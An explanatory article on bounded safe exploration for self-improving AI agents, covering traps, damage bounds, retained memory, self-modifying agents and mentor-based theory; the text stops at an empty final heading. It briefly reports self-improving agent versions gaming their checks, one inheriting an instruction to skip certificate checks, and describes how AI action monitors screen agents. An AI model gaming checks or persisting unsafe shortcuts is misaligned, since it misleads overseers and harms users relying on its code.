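# Bounded safe exploration: how self-improving AI agents can learn by trial and error while the damage is capped

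## Trial and error, irreversible harm and the idea of a bound

Bounded safe exploration is an approach to building AI agents that learn by trial and error. An agent here is a program that takes actions, observes the results and uses them to choose its next action. It may steer a robot, or it may be a language model that runs commands on a computer. The agent is allowed to try actions whose results it cannot foresee, without a person approving each one, while some other mechanism limits the harm a bad trial can do. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, and from research on programs that improve themselves.

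Exploration means taking an action partly to learn what it does. An agent that always repeats its best-known action never finds out whether a better one exists. The standard exploration methods are crude. Epsilon-greedy exploration picks the best-known action most of the time and a random one with a small probability, epsilon. R-max treats every untried action as though it would give a high reward, so the agent tries it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that neither method is designed to avoid danger. It adds that a more sophisticated explorer could be worse, since a coherent bad plan can do more damage than random actions.

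If anything, agents built on language models explore too little. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a habit they call premature exploitation, in which an agent in an unfamiliar setting acts on what its training suggests and misreads how the particular tool or screen works. Their remedy is to have the agent explore for a fixed number of steps and write down what it finds before it is given a task. They tried this in a simulated household, a simulated science world and a crafting game, where trying everything does no real damage. Exploring the same way on a company's live servers could do a great deal of damage.

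### When a mistake lasts

An agent that loses an Atari game can start again, but a robot that drives off a cliff may be too badly damaged to keep learning. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses this contrast to point out a problem with the algorithms of its time, which learned about bad states only by visiting them.

A trap is a state or effect from which no later action can recover. For single tasks, *TW-CRL* (2025) formally defines a trap state as one from which every action leads to another trap state. Its example is a robot that is supposed to push an object across a table but pushes it off the edge. Nothing marks the edge as special, and the robot receives no penalty when the object falls. Many traps, like this one, leave the agent in working order. A software agent can keep running after it deletes the only copy of a file.

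Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes an ergodic environment, in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. Such an environment has no traps, so "every mistake can be recovered from", as *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) puts it. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) observes that most methods with performance guarantees assume either that no mistake is fatal or that many fatal mistakes during training are acceptable. The second assumption holds in a simulator. Outside one, the agent needs to know something about the danger beforehand or get help from somebody who does (a proof that some outside help is needed comes later).

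Small risks also add up faster than intuition suggests. Suppose each trial carries a 0.1% chance of irreversible loss. The chance of surviving one trial is 0.999, and the chance of surviving $n$ independent trials is $0.999^n$. So the chance of at least one loss in 1,000 trials is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

If each trial independently carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of irreversible harm, the chance of at least one such harm is 9.5% over 100 trials, about 63% over 1,000, and above 99% over 5,000. To keep the total risk over 1,000 trials to 1%, the risk per trial would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000.

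The calculation treats the trials as independent. If all thousand trials repeated one action that was either always harmless or always fatal, the first trial would show which it was, and the total risk would stay at 0.1%. Exploration is usually closer to the independent case because its purpose is to try something new each time.

Averages can hide the risk of irreversible harm. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but runs through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance on each trip that somebody destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, so a designer who compares these averages would choose the direct route. Over many trips, however, the robot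 will almost certainly be destroyed. When the expected total accounts for the trips that a destroyed robot never makes, the safe route is ahead from the 23rd trip onward.

### Bounded exploration

Amodei and colleagues list "bounded exploration" as one of six routes to safe exploration. It applies when the designers know that part of the state space (the set of all situations the agent could be in) is safe, and that even the worst action there would cause only recoverable or limited harm. The agent may then "run freely within those bounds". Their example is a quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors. When it is far enough above the ground, it can try any maneuver, because a human or another control program will have time to rescue it.

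This is attractive because nobody has to judge the maneuvers one by one. But somebody must first establish that the rescuer can catch the drone from any tumble it might get into, that the altitude reading is right, and that the drone cannot leave the region before anyone reacts. With a model of how the drone moves, the system can also refuse an action that would carry the drone outside the region, but then the model has to be right.

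The other five routes attack the problem from different sides, and a designer can combine them:

- *Risk-sensitive criteria* change what the agent optimizes. It aims for a good worst case, a small probability of a very bad result or a low variance, where an ordinary learner would go for the best average.
- *Demonstrations* let the agent start from expert behavior and explore only modest departures from it.
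- *Simulation* moves the mistakes to a place where they are cheap. Amodei and colleagues expected that some real-world exploration would probably always remain, because simulators miss things.
- *Trusted policy oversight* permits an action only if an already trusted policy (a rule for choosing actions) could recover from it. Diving toward the ground is fine as long as the trusted policy can pull out in time.
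- *Human oversight* sends doubtful actions to a person. Exploring agents may need to make too many such actions, or make them too fast, for anyone to judge.

Designers can also hard-code safeguards, such as a collision-avoidance routine that takes over whenever a robot helicopter gets too low. Amodei and colleagues grant that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance, but they doubt it would work for an agent running a power grid.

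### Bounded self-improvement

A floor on the drone's altitude does not determine what the drone's controller will be like after a thousand flights, which is the concern of the second root. In recursive self-improvement, a system uses its present abilities to make better and better changes to itself. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, a technical report from Reykjavik University (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013), proposed growing such a system from a "seed", a small amount of code and knowledge supplied by the designers. The system would be limited in three ways. The designers would give it a mission with goals and constraints. It could never rewrite some of its parts, above all the part that manages its motivations. And it would have limited computing power, time, memory and knowledge.

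Their prototype, S1, learned to conduct interviews by watching two of its developers do so. In the first experiment, the developers talked about colored cubes and spheres on a table, and S1 could take either role without error after watching for about two and a half minutes. The second experiment was about recycling, used a vocabulary of 100 words, and took about 20 hours of observation. Nivel and colleagues reported no mistakes in that one either, though *About Understanding* (Thórisson, Kremelberg and colleagues, 2016) mentions four minor grammatical errors in 73 utterances. The result is impressive for so small a seed, but S1 learned by observation and never had to try a dangerous action to find out what it did, so the experiments offer hardly any evidence on whether the limits would contain a harmful trial.

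In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016) later described more clearly how a system could accept changes to itself. They distrusted the usual plan of having the system prove that a change is safe before making it, because such a proof holds only under its assumptions, and assumptions about the real world are always incomplete. In their design, knowledge consists of very small pieces called granules. When a prediction fails or a goal succeeds unexpectedly, the system adds granules that might explain the surprise. Each new granule starts with very low confidence and at first may only produce predictions. It gains influence over the system's goals and actions only if those predictions hold up, and otherwise the system eventually deletes it. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, a talk with the same title as the 2013 report, Steunebrink (2017) said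 that a self-modification must be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible.

This approach relies on experience instead of proof, which requires another assumption. Steunebrink and colleagues suppose that the world has regularities to exploit and is "not too deceptive and adversarial", especially early on, when a teacher and guardian should be present. They also want people to test the system regularly as it grows, before it becomes too powerful or capable of deception. These tests matter because confidence in a granule depends on how well it predicts, and an accurate prediction of a command's effects is as useful to a harmful plan as to a good one. The designers recognized this and separated the question of whether a change damages existing knowledge from the question of whether it leads to acts that break a constraint. They left the second question to a theory of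 testing that they had only begun to work out. The method also takes a lot of labor, and Davey (2016), in *How Can AI Learn to Be Safe?*, describes extensive in-person work to teach the machine like a child.

Recent writers often use "bounded" in another sense, to describe a limit on progress. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) contrasts bounded self-refinement with open-ended self-improvement, where the bound is on how far a system can get without new data, computing power or contact with an environment. A system could reach that limit early and still do plenty of harm on the way.

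### Three places for a bound

Comparing the two roots shows three places where a designer can set a limit. A software agent that tidies a company's customer database can illustrate them.

The designer can limit where the agent acts, for instance by giving it a copy of the database and no access to the original. The quadcopter's safe altitude is a bound of this kind. The designer can also limit what an attempt leaves behind, for instance by running each attempt in a transaction that is undone if the attempt fails. Finally, the designer can limit which changes to the agent persist, including the scripts it saves, the notes it writes to memory and the new weights it adopts. The granules are a limit of this third kind. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) distinguishes improvement within a single task, lasting improvement of the system, and improvement of the improving process itself. Limits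 on which changes persist become important as soon as an agent goes beyond improvement within a single task.

A bound on the damage an agent can do while experimenting does not limit the damage it can do later with what it keeps. Suppose the agent, working on a copy of the customer database, writes a script that merges customers with the same surname and birthday. Every trial stays inside the copy, but the test data happen to contain no twins, so the error goes unnoticed. The agent saves the script and runs it the next week on the real database, where it merges the records of twins. Conversely, a strict test for new scripts does not help if the agent has already e-mailed four hundred customers while experimenting.

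### Four strengths of a bound

A damage bound is a stated limit on the harm that exploration may cause, along with the conditions under which that limit holds. People who call a system "safe" may mean any of several bounds, which differ in strength. The strictest allows no violations. A weaker one allows a violation during the run with at most a small probability, usually written $\delta$ (delta). Another keeps the expected cost, meaning the average over many imagined runs, below a limit. The last requires only that the end state be no worse than the start, whatever happened in between. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven commonly used formal constraints, including versions of the first three.

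The delivery robot shows how one of these bounds can be met while another is broken. The robot makes ten trips, and any damage to it counts as a violation. $\delta$ is 10%, and the limit on expected cost is 50 points. The end state includes only the robot's condition. The crowd is as before, and a wreck costs 1,000 points. There is now also a narrow alley where the robot gets a scratch on half its trips.

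| Plan for ten trips | No violation ever | Violation probability at most 10% | Expected cost at most 50 | End state no worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Crowd, 1% chance of a wreck per trip | no | yes (9.6%) | no (96) | no |
| Alley, each scratch costs 2 points | no | no (99.9%) | yes (10) | no |
| Alley, a workshop repairs each scratch for 20 points | no | no (99.9%) | no (100) | yes |

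Each of the three risky plans passes exactly one test, a different one in each case. The probability limit allows the crowd and rules out the scratches because it does not measure how bad a violation is. The cost limit does, but an expected cost of 10 points can also come from a one-in-a-million chance of losing ten million points. The repaired robot is as good as new at the end of every day, despite a day full of violations. That is acceptable when the violations damage paintwork, but would not be if they injured pedestrians.

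Wachi and colleagues note that the probability of at least one violation is never larger than the expected number of violations, so a designer who keeps the expected number below 0.1 also keeps the probability below 10%. However, a low probability does not guarantee a low expected number. A run with a 5% chance of a hundred violations, and otherwise none, has an expected number of five.

In practice, the most common formulation limits expected cost. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this is not the same as limiting the probability of harm, and that the usual algorithms generally do not guarantee that the constraint holds throughout learning. The paper's method covers both kinds of constraint. It guarantees that any excess over the limit stays within a margin over $K$ successive policy updates, with probability at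 least $1 - K\bar\delta$, where $\bar\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails at a single update. For 99% confidence over 1,000 updates, $\bar\delta$ must be 0.001%. The margin shrinks as the agent gathers more trial runs per update and as its estimates become less biased. Mestres and colleagues trained the policies in simulation, where falls cause no physical damage, and then ran them on a humanoid robot and a small drone. They acknowledge that this implementation does not meet some of the theory's assumptions.

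## How structured trial and error improves an agent

Each of these bounds slows the agent's work or forbids some actions, so it matters how much the agent gains from the trials they allow. That depends on how it chooses its trials and what it keeps from them.

### The loop

Structured trial and error has five steps. The agent states a guess about how something works. It picks the test that uses the fewest resources among those whose results would depend on whether the guess is right. It runs the test from a known state, so leftovers from earlier attempts cannot affect the result. It records what happened and then revises the guess.

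Suppose a website broke after somebody installed 16 updates, exactly one of which is at fault. An agent that changes settings at random may stumble on a fix or break something else, and one that only reloads the page will keep seeing the same error. Removing one update at a time finds the culprit in about eight tests on average. Removing half of the suspects at a time always finds it in four, because either result rules out half of those that remain. Each test also has to start from the same known state. If the first test removes eight updates and the site recovers, the agent has to put them back before the second test, or the site will work whatever it removes next.

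Language-model agents really do retry blindly. Ye and colleagues describe one that had to cool a mug in a simulated kitchen. After a long search it found the mug, then gave the command to cool it with the fridge while standing somewhere else. The simulator replied "Nothing happens." The agent gave the same command in each of its last five steps and ran out of time. (An experiment in cloud repair, in the section on undoing failed attempts, returns to retries.)

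Even when retrying is sensible, revising an earlier attempt can work better. Jaiswal (2026), in *Towards Smarter and Safer Self-Improving AI*, compared the two in image generation, using prompts that combined many requirements. Each method had a budget of 16 image operations. One generated 16 independent images. The other generated a single image, then repeatedly edited it to fix problems that a second model pointed out. Revision met all the requirements 17.1 percentage points more often, although each edit took about 1.4 times as much computation as a new image. The best plan mixed the two, with eight steps on each of two images, but it was barely ahead of pure revision (69.6% against 69.2%). These gains depend on the second model's criticism, and Jaiswal warns that a systematic error in that criticism can grow from one edit to the next.

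The recording step is easy to get wrong. In another of Jaiswal's experiments, an agent improved machine-learning programs by changing the code, training for at most ten minutes, and keeping the change only if the score rose. In a task that involved telling dogs from cats, it tried averaging the program's predictions over each picture and its mirror image, and the program crashed. The agent recorded this as an invalid run and left the idea open. After a repair, the same idea reduced the error measure by about 4%. If the agent had recorded that mirroring did not work, later sessions would probably have avoided it.

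### Training an agent to explore

Exploring well is a skill that training can improve or damage. To measure it, Ye and colleagues take a list of checkpoints from a simulator's internal records. A checkpoint can be a room, an object or a possible action, such as opening a drawer. Their measure, Exploration Checkpoint Coverage, is the share of the $M$ checkpoints $c_1, \dots, c_M$ that the agent discovers during an exploring run $\tau$:

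$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[c_i \in \tau],$$

where the term inside the sum is 1 if the agent discovered the checkpoint and 0 if it did not. A simple program does the checking by matching text, so no other model has to judge the run.

Ordinary training on tasks reduced coverage, from 28.5% to 18.8% for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. One agent trained this way was told to explore a bedroom and declared itself finished after one step. An agent that had also been trained to explore spent 49 steps in the same bedroom and covered 87% of the checkpoints. For instance, it tried to pick up a laptop while holding a book and learned that it could carry only one object at a time.

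The training alternates between two kinds of practice. In task practice, the agent earns a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. In exploration practice it has no task, and its reward is its coverage. Either way, the model makes eight attempts from the same starting point, and attempt $i$ with reward $R_i$ receives the score

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. Training makes the attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. In the ratios that Ye and colleagues tried, five task attempts to one exploration attempt worked best.

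The results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over the simulated household, the science world and the crafting game, were as follows.

| Training | Success when starting the task at once | Success when exploring first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Exploration only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Both, alternating | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Most of the improvement came from task practice, which added 50.5 points. Exploration practice added another 3.3, and a chance to look around before the task added 2.3 more. Without exploration practice, looking around first was slightly harmful. Even with exploration practice, when the explorer had only ten steps, its notes lowered the success of the agent that read them.

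Exploration should matter most where the agent's habits no longer work. Ye and colleagues tested this by altering the household in three ways, with 274 test cases for each. They moved objects to unexpected places, changed what the agent had to do before it could use something, or added decoys such as extra books. The agent trained only on tasks got much worse. The agent with both kinds of training had the highest success rate and the smallest drop when it explored first. But these were altered versions of a familiar game, and an entirely new kind of task could be much harder.

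The coverage reward has a drawback outside a simulator, because an action counts as discovered only when the agent successfully performs it. On a company's server, an agent would earn reward for running the delete command unless the designers had left it off the list of rewarded actions. The exploration prompt asks the agent to track which actions are reversible, but an agent that learns this by trying them finds out that an action is irreversible only after taking it.

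### What the agent keeps

After a task, an agent may keep nothing, or it may keep notes, programs, changes to its own code or changes to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). What it keeps determines how the experience helps later and how long a mistake lasts.

| What the agent keeps | What it brings to an unseen task | How long a mistake lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the present task | Only what the model already knew | Until the task ends, apart from effects on the outside world |
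| Written notes | Facts and advice that the agent has to find and apply | Until somebody corrects or deletes the note |
| Skills or tools | Programs that are ready to run | Until somebody repairs the program; it can do damage at every use |
| Its own code | A different way of working on every task | Through all later versions that inherit the code |
| Model weights | Different habits, with nothing to look up | Until further training removes it or somebody restores the old weights |

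Well-known systems such as Reflexion and Voyager, both published in 2023, introduced many researchers to the methods in the middle rows of the table. Reflexion, by Noah Shinn and colleagues, had a language model write a short comment on each failed attempt and read it before trying the same task again. Voyager, by Guanzhi Wang and colleagues, played the video game Minecraft. When it managed something new, it saved the working program to a library and could call it later as part of a larger plan.

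In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues extended the idea to the agent's own code with the Darwin Gödel Machine. It starts with one coding agent and builds up an archive of versions. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favoring versions that score well and have few descendants. The parent edits its own code in response to logged failures, and the system tests the resulting child on programming problems. A child that can still edit code joins the archive even if it scores lower than its parent, since a weak version may be a step toward a strong one. On SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, success rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The weights of the underlying model never changed. (Some versions also gamed the checks, which the section on tests that the agent can influence describes.)

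Later work found that maintaining notes is harder than collecting them. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that, in every run, lessons from a handful of failed tasks improved results on 86 tasks not used in learning. However, *Hippo* (2026) found that an agent that keeps adding notes without merging and pruning them loses its early gains and can end up performing worse than an agent with no memory. One reason may be that agents are poor at correcting what they have written. *EvoMemBench* (2026) found that memory methods helped agents retain facts, but their accuracy dropped sharply when new information contradicted the old.

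The size of a skill matters a good deal. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) distinguishes agents that learn a skill from a whole task from agents that split the task up and learn from each part. The customer-database agent from earlier might save a program for its entire weekly cleanup, or one that only recognizes badly formatted telephone numbers. The smaller program can be reused in more tasks, so an error in it would also affect more of them.

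Work on agents that change their own code has gone in two directions. *SelfSearch* (2026) guides each revision during the search by the records of earlier ones instead of benchmark scores, and its final agents still did better than the initial ones on three benchmarks. Hyperagents goes further than the Darwin Gödel Machine by letting the part that makes improvements also rewrite its own procedure. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which a mistake persisted in such a system. Some practice tasks used self-signed certificates, which programs normally reject when making a secure connection, so the system added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement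 on clean practice tasks.

Training an agent's weights is different because it needs some success to build on. In *OPD-Evolver* (2026), training by trial and error raised success in a simple room of a dungeon game from 80.4% to 100%. On a level that required finding a key, it raised success from 0% to only 3.9%. This is probably because, under the formula for $A_i$, every score is zero when all the attempts in a group fail, so the model learns nothing from them.

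### Research agents that keep their experience

A stricter test of retained experience is whether it helps with the next problem. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents sequences of related machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes per problem. Each agent worked through every sequence twice, once keeping its conversation, files and results from problem to problem and once starting afresh on each problem. The model weights stayed fixed in both runs.

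They measured the quality of the final solution on a scale of 0 to 100, and also a kind of speed. If $r(t)$ is the best score the agent has reached by time $t$ and $B$ is the time allowed, the speed measure is

$$U = \frac{1}{B}\int_0^B r(t)\,dt.$$

An agent that starts at zero, reaches 80 points after 5 of its 30 minutes and then stops improving scores about 67 on this measure. If it takes 15 minutes to reach 80, it scores 40. An agent can therefore gain a lot by improving sooner, even if its final result is no better, and that is mostly what happened.

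| Model | Final score, starting afresh | Change in final score with experience | Change in speed measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 | +6.1 |
| Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 | +7.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 | +21.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 | +3.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 | +20.9 |

A quarter of the way through the time allowed, the agents with experience led by an average of 24 points. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. When Qin and colleagues subtracted the head start and the quality of the first solution, no agent had any advantage left. Experience gave these agents a better start but did not make them better at searching from there. Most of the comparisons rest on a single pair of runs, so the small differences in final score may be noise.

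In a separate test, each agent started afresh but could read summaries of its earlier experiments, and this experience sometimes did harm. Some very specific summaries led Sonnet 4.6 to stick with a weaker type of forecasting model. Other agents applied an old lesson too strongly, or replaced a solid solution with one that looked better only on the practice data.

Jaiswal tested a separate system on six problems, with 40 attempts at each. Agents with shared notes did better than agents without them on five of the six, but the average gain was only about 1%, and the notes required extra model calls. The records do show the agent applying lessons from one problem to another. On a leaf-disease problem, it found that slow data loading was holding back training. It checked for the same fault on the dogs-and-cats problem, sped up the loading, and cut the error by 9.3%. Averaging the model's weights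 over time also worked so well on dogs and cats that the agent recommended it in the notes for image problems generally. After the method failed on two plant-disease problems, the agent revised the notes to say that each new problem needed its own check.

### Exploration or a stronger model

The table from Qin and colleagues allows a comparison between experience and a better base model (the language model the agent runs on). Sonnet 4.6 scores about 78 points with experience, while Opus 5 scores 79.9 without it. GPT-5.4 scores about 73 with experience, while GPT-5.6-Sol scores 80.5 without it. In both families, switching to the stronger model raised the score more than experience did. The comparison is loose because Sonnet and Opus are different product lines and most of the scores come from single runs.

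A likely explanation is that these problems mostly call for general skill in machine learning, which a stronger model already has. But an agent can't work out from general skill alone which drawer holds the mug. In tasks like this, a stronger model seems to help by exploring better. Ye and colleagues had several models explore and gave their notes to the same small agent, the untrained Qwen3-4B. Its own notes lowered its success by 2.2 points, while notes from GPT-4.1 raised it by 2.0 and notes from Claude Opus 4.5 by 8.6. Opus 4.5, which is already a year old, had covered 89.5% of the checkpoints without any special training, so exploring too little may be largely a weakness of smaller models.

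Retained experience still helps strong models in some settings. *Hippo* reports gains even with GPT-5.6, and the improvements that *SelfSearch* found carried over when a different model ran the agent, which suggests that they did not only fix one model's quirks. A lesson's value also depends on whether the agent can act on it. A note about how to grip an object, for example, is probably of little use to a model that cannot change the grip. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), GPT-6 Astra operated a robot. Written lessons raised its success on one group of tasks from 0 out of 20 to 18 out of 20 when it controlled the movements directly. In another set of tests, where a separately trained control program made the movements, the lessons raised success only from 44.4% to 46.7%.

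So exploration helps most when the missing knowledge is local and the agent can use it. The base model has so far mattered more for general competence. But the effects of exploration and the base model are getting harder to separate, because AI agents now do part of the research that produces the next base model.

### How much people still steer

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, explains the scale. At the top level, an AI works with no human involvement, which Claude did not do in any of the work measured. One level down, the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work.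 The share it led had been below 1% in February.

To get these numbers, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude then studied how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. The ratings could therefore reflect Claude's blind spots about its own work.

Google DeepMind gave a more cautious account in October. Its AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The lab saw no significant speed-up in its overall progress. Yet The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that by late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Both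 statements can be true only if AI's help mainly kept progress on its earlier trend, or if much changed within weeks. The 88% is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 26%, because the DeepMind figure counts code changes and the Anthropic figure counts research tasks.

Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions, the part of the loop where human judgment might seem hardest to replace. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

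People already see very little of what Anthropic's agents do. 凤凰网 reports that the agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. An automatic monitor checks actions before they take effect, and it blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. A second monitor reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer.

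## Why an agent without outside help cannot avoid every trap

Since so few of an agent's decisions ever reach a person, it would be convenient if the agent could learn about traps by itself. In general it cannot, however intelligent it is. The argument has four premises:

- Some mistakes are irreparable.
- Nothing the agent can observe beforehand distinguishes these mistakes from harmless actions.
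- The agent has to act, so it cannot wait or refuse.
- The agent finds out what an action does only by trying it.

If new situations keep arriving, such an agent will eventually try something it cannot recover from.

Imagine ten rooms in a row, each with two identical doors. One door leads to the next room and the other is fatal. The safe door in one room gives no clue to the safe door in another. The agent has an even chance in each room, so the chance that it gets through all ten is

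$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1024}.$$

Always taking the left door gives the agent the same chance of avoiding the trap as tossing a coin or calculating for a year. A good memory doesn't help, because the agent can only remember rooms it has already been in.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* reduces the problem to two possible worlds. In one, action *a* earns a point every time, and action *b* traps the agent in a state where it can never earn points. In the other, the effects are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in has no basis for choosing, so every algorithm does badly in at least one of the two worlds.

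### Agents that insist on finding the best policy

Outside the ten rooms, an agent can often protect itself by sticking to what has worked so far, but then it misses out on anything better. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* shows what happens to agents that don't accept this compromise. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer program could describe, its prospects eventually approach the best attainable from wherever it then is. This standard is modest, since even an agent in a trap meets it automatically when nothing better is attainable from there.

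Even so, Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that such an agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. "Incapacitated" means that the agent no longer gets any recognizable opportunity to bring about its own destruction. In the real world, a capable agent could only be in that position if it had lost most of its abilities. The theorem assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", a course of action that leads to near-maximal rewards forever.

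Suppose the agent tries some plan five times in a situation that keeps recurring, then gives it up. Some computable world matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in that world a sixth attempt would lead to maximal rewards forever. To be optimal there too, the agent has to make the sixth attempt, and by the same reasoning a seventh, and so on. It therefore tries every plan infinitely often. If one of the plans destroys it with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time, its chance of surviving $k$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, which approaches zero as $k$ grows.

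As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing a great deal. By choosing not to jump, he gave up on asymptotic optimality.

An artificial agent can give up exploring too. Cohen, Catt and Hutter describe one that chooses between an action that always gives half a point and another that may start giving a full point at some unknown date, or never. At the start, trying the uncertain action once is worthwhile. After a failed try at step 100, the agent puts the probability that the action will never give a point at 102 in 103, and it stops trying. The theorem doesn't apply to agents like this. They would still have at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of avoiding every trap in the ten rooms, where they have no familiar action to fall back on.

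### Asking a mentor

The obvious remedy is to let the agent ask somebody. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out how much asking is necessary. In their model the agent faces $T$ situations in turn. In round $t$ it sees a situation $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, a person or trusted system that shows what it would do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through all $T$ rounds. The agent's regret is the difference between the mentor's chance and its own:

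$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t),$$

where $\pi^m(x_t)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x_t$.

Most learning theory adds payoffs across rounds rather than multiplying them. One fatal round in a thousand lowers a sum by a thousandth but reduces a product to zero. The usual goal, that average regret per round goes to zero, is therefore too weak here, and Plaut and colleagues aim for total regret to go to zero as $T$ grows.

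The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life people can observe whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. An answer can be reused in similar situations under an assumption called *local generalization*, which is that if the agent is in situation $x$ but uses advice the mentor gave in situation $x'$, the loss in safety is at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the two situations.

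Even with this assumption, if the number of questions the agent asks grows more slowly than the number of rounds, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case. This means the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The ten rooms show part of the reason. An agent that may ask about nine of them still has only an even chance of surviving, because the nine answers reveal nothing about the tenth room. Local generalization rules out such sharp differences between neighboring situations, so the proof uses many small dangers instead. It represents each situation as a number between 0 and 1 and divides this range into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and which one is safe doesn't depend on the other sections. The other action carries a small danger that is greatest in the middle of the section and falls to zero at its edges.

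With a million rounds, 10,000 sections, $L = 1$ and 1,000 questions, the agent asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections. It has to guess in those sections and is wrong about half the time, which makes some 450,000 wrong actions. Each is fatal with an average probability of only 1 in 40,000, but the chance of surviving all of them is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000. The number of sections has to lie between the number of questions and the number of rounds, because with too few sections the questions would cover them all, and with too many each mistake would carry too little risk to add up.

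### When a few questions are enough

This construction works because the mentor's policy can follow any pattern at all. Plaut and colleagues also proved that when the policy comes from a learnable class, both the regret and the share of rounds with a question go to zero. One measure of learnability is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations in which the class allows every possible pattern of answers. If the mentor always takes action 1 above some cutoff and action 0 below it, the dimension is 1, and each answer narrows down the cutoff. For the ten rooms it is 10, and every further room adds one. (A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are not too concentrated on a few points. If an adversary picks them, the theorem needs a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, to be finite.)

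The algorithm combines a standard learning method, Hedge, with a rule for when to ask the mentor. Hedge keeps a weight for each candidate policy. Occasionally, at random, the agent asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer. In the other rounds, it draws a policy according to the weights and uses it to propose an action. Before acting, the agent looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor.

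Hedge limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how much each mistake can add to the risk. The proof then multiplies these two limits. If a single number describes each situation, the agent can make on the order of 100 mistakes in a million rounds, each adding about 1 in 10,000 to the risk, for a total of about 1%. It asks roughly 100,000 questions over those rounds. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they only indicate the scale.

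The bounds get much worse when describing a situation takes more numbers. With ten numbers, the same calculation gives a regret of about 0.5 and about 720,000 questions in a million rounds, so the agent still relies heavily on its mentor. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so an agent that does nearly as well as a reckless mentor can be nearly as reckless. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no mentor for it is almost always safe.

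### Earning rewards as well as surviving

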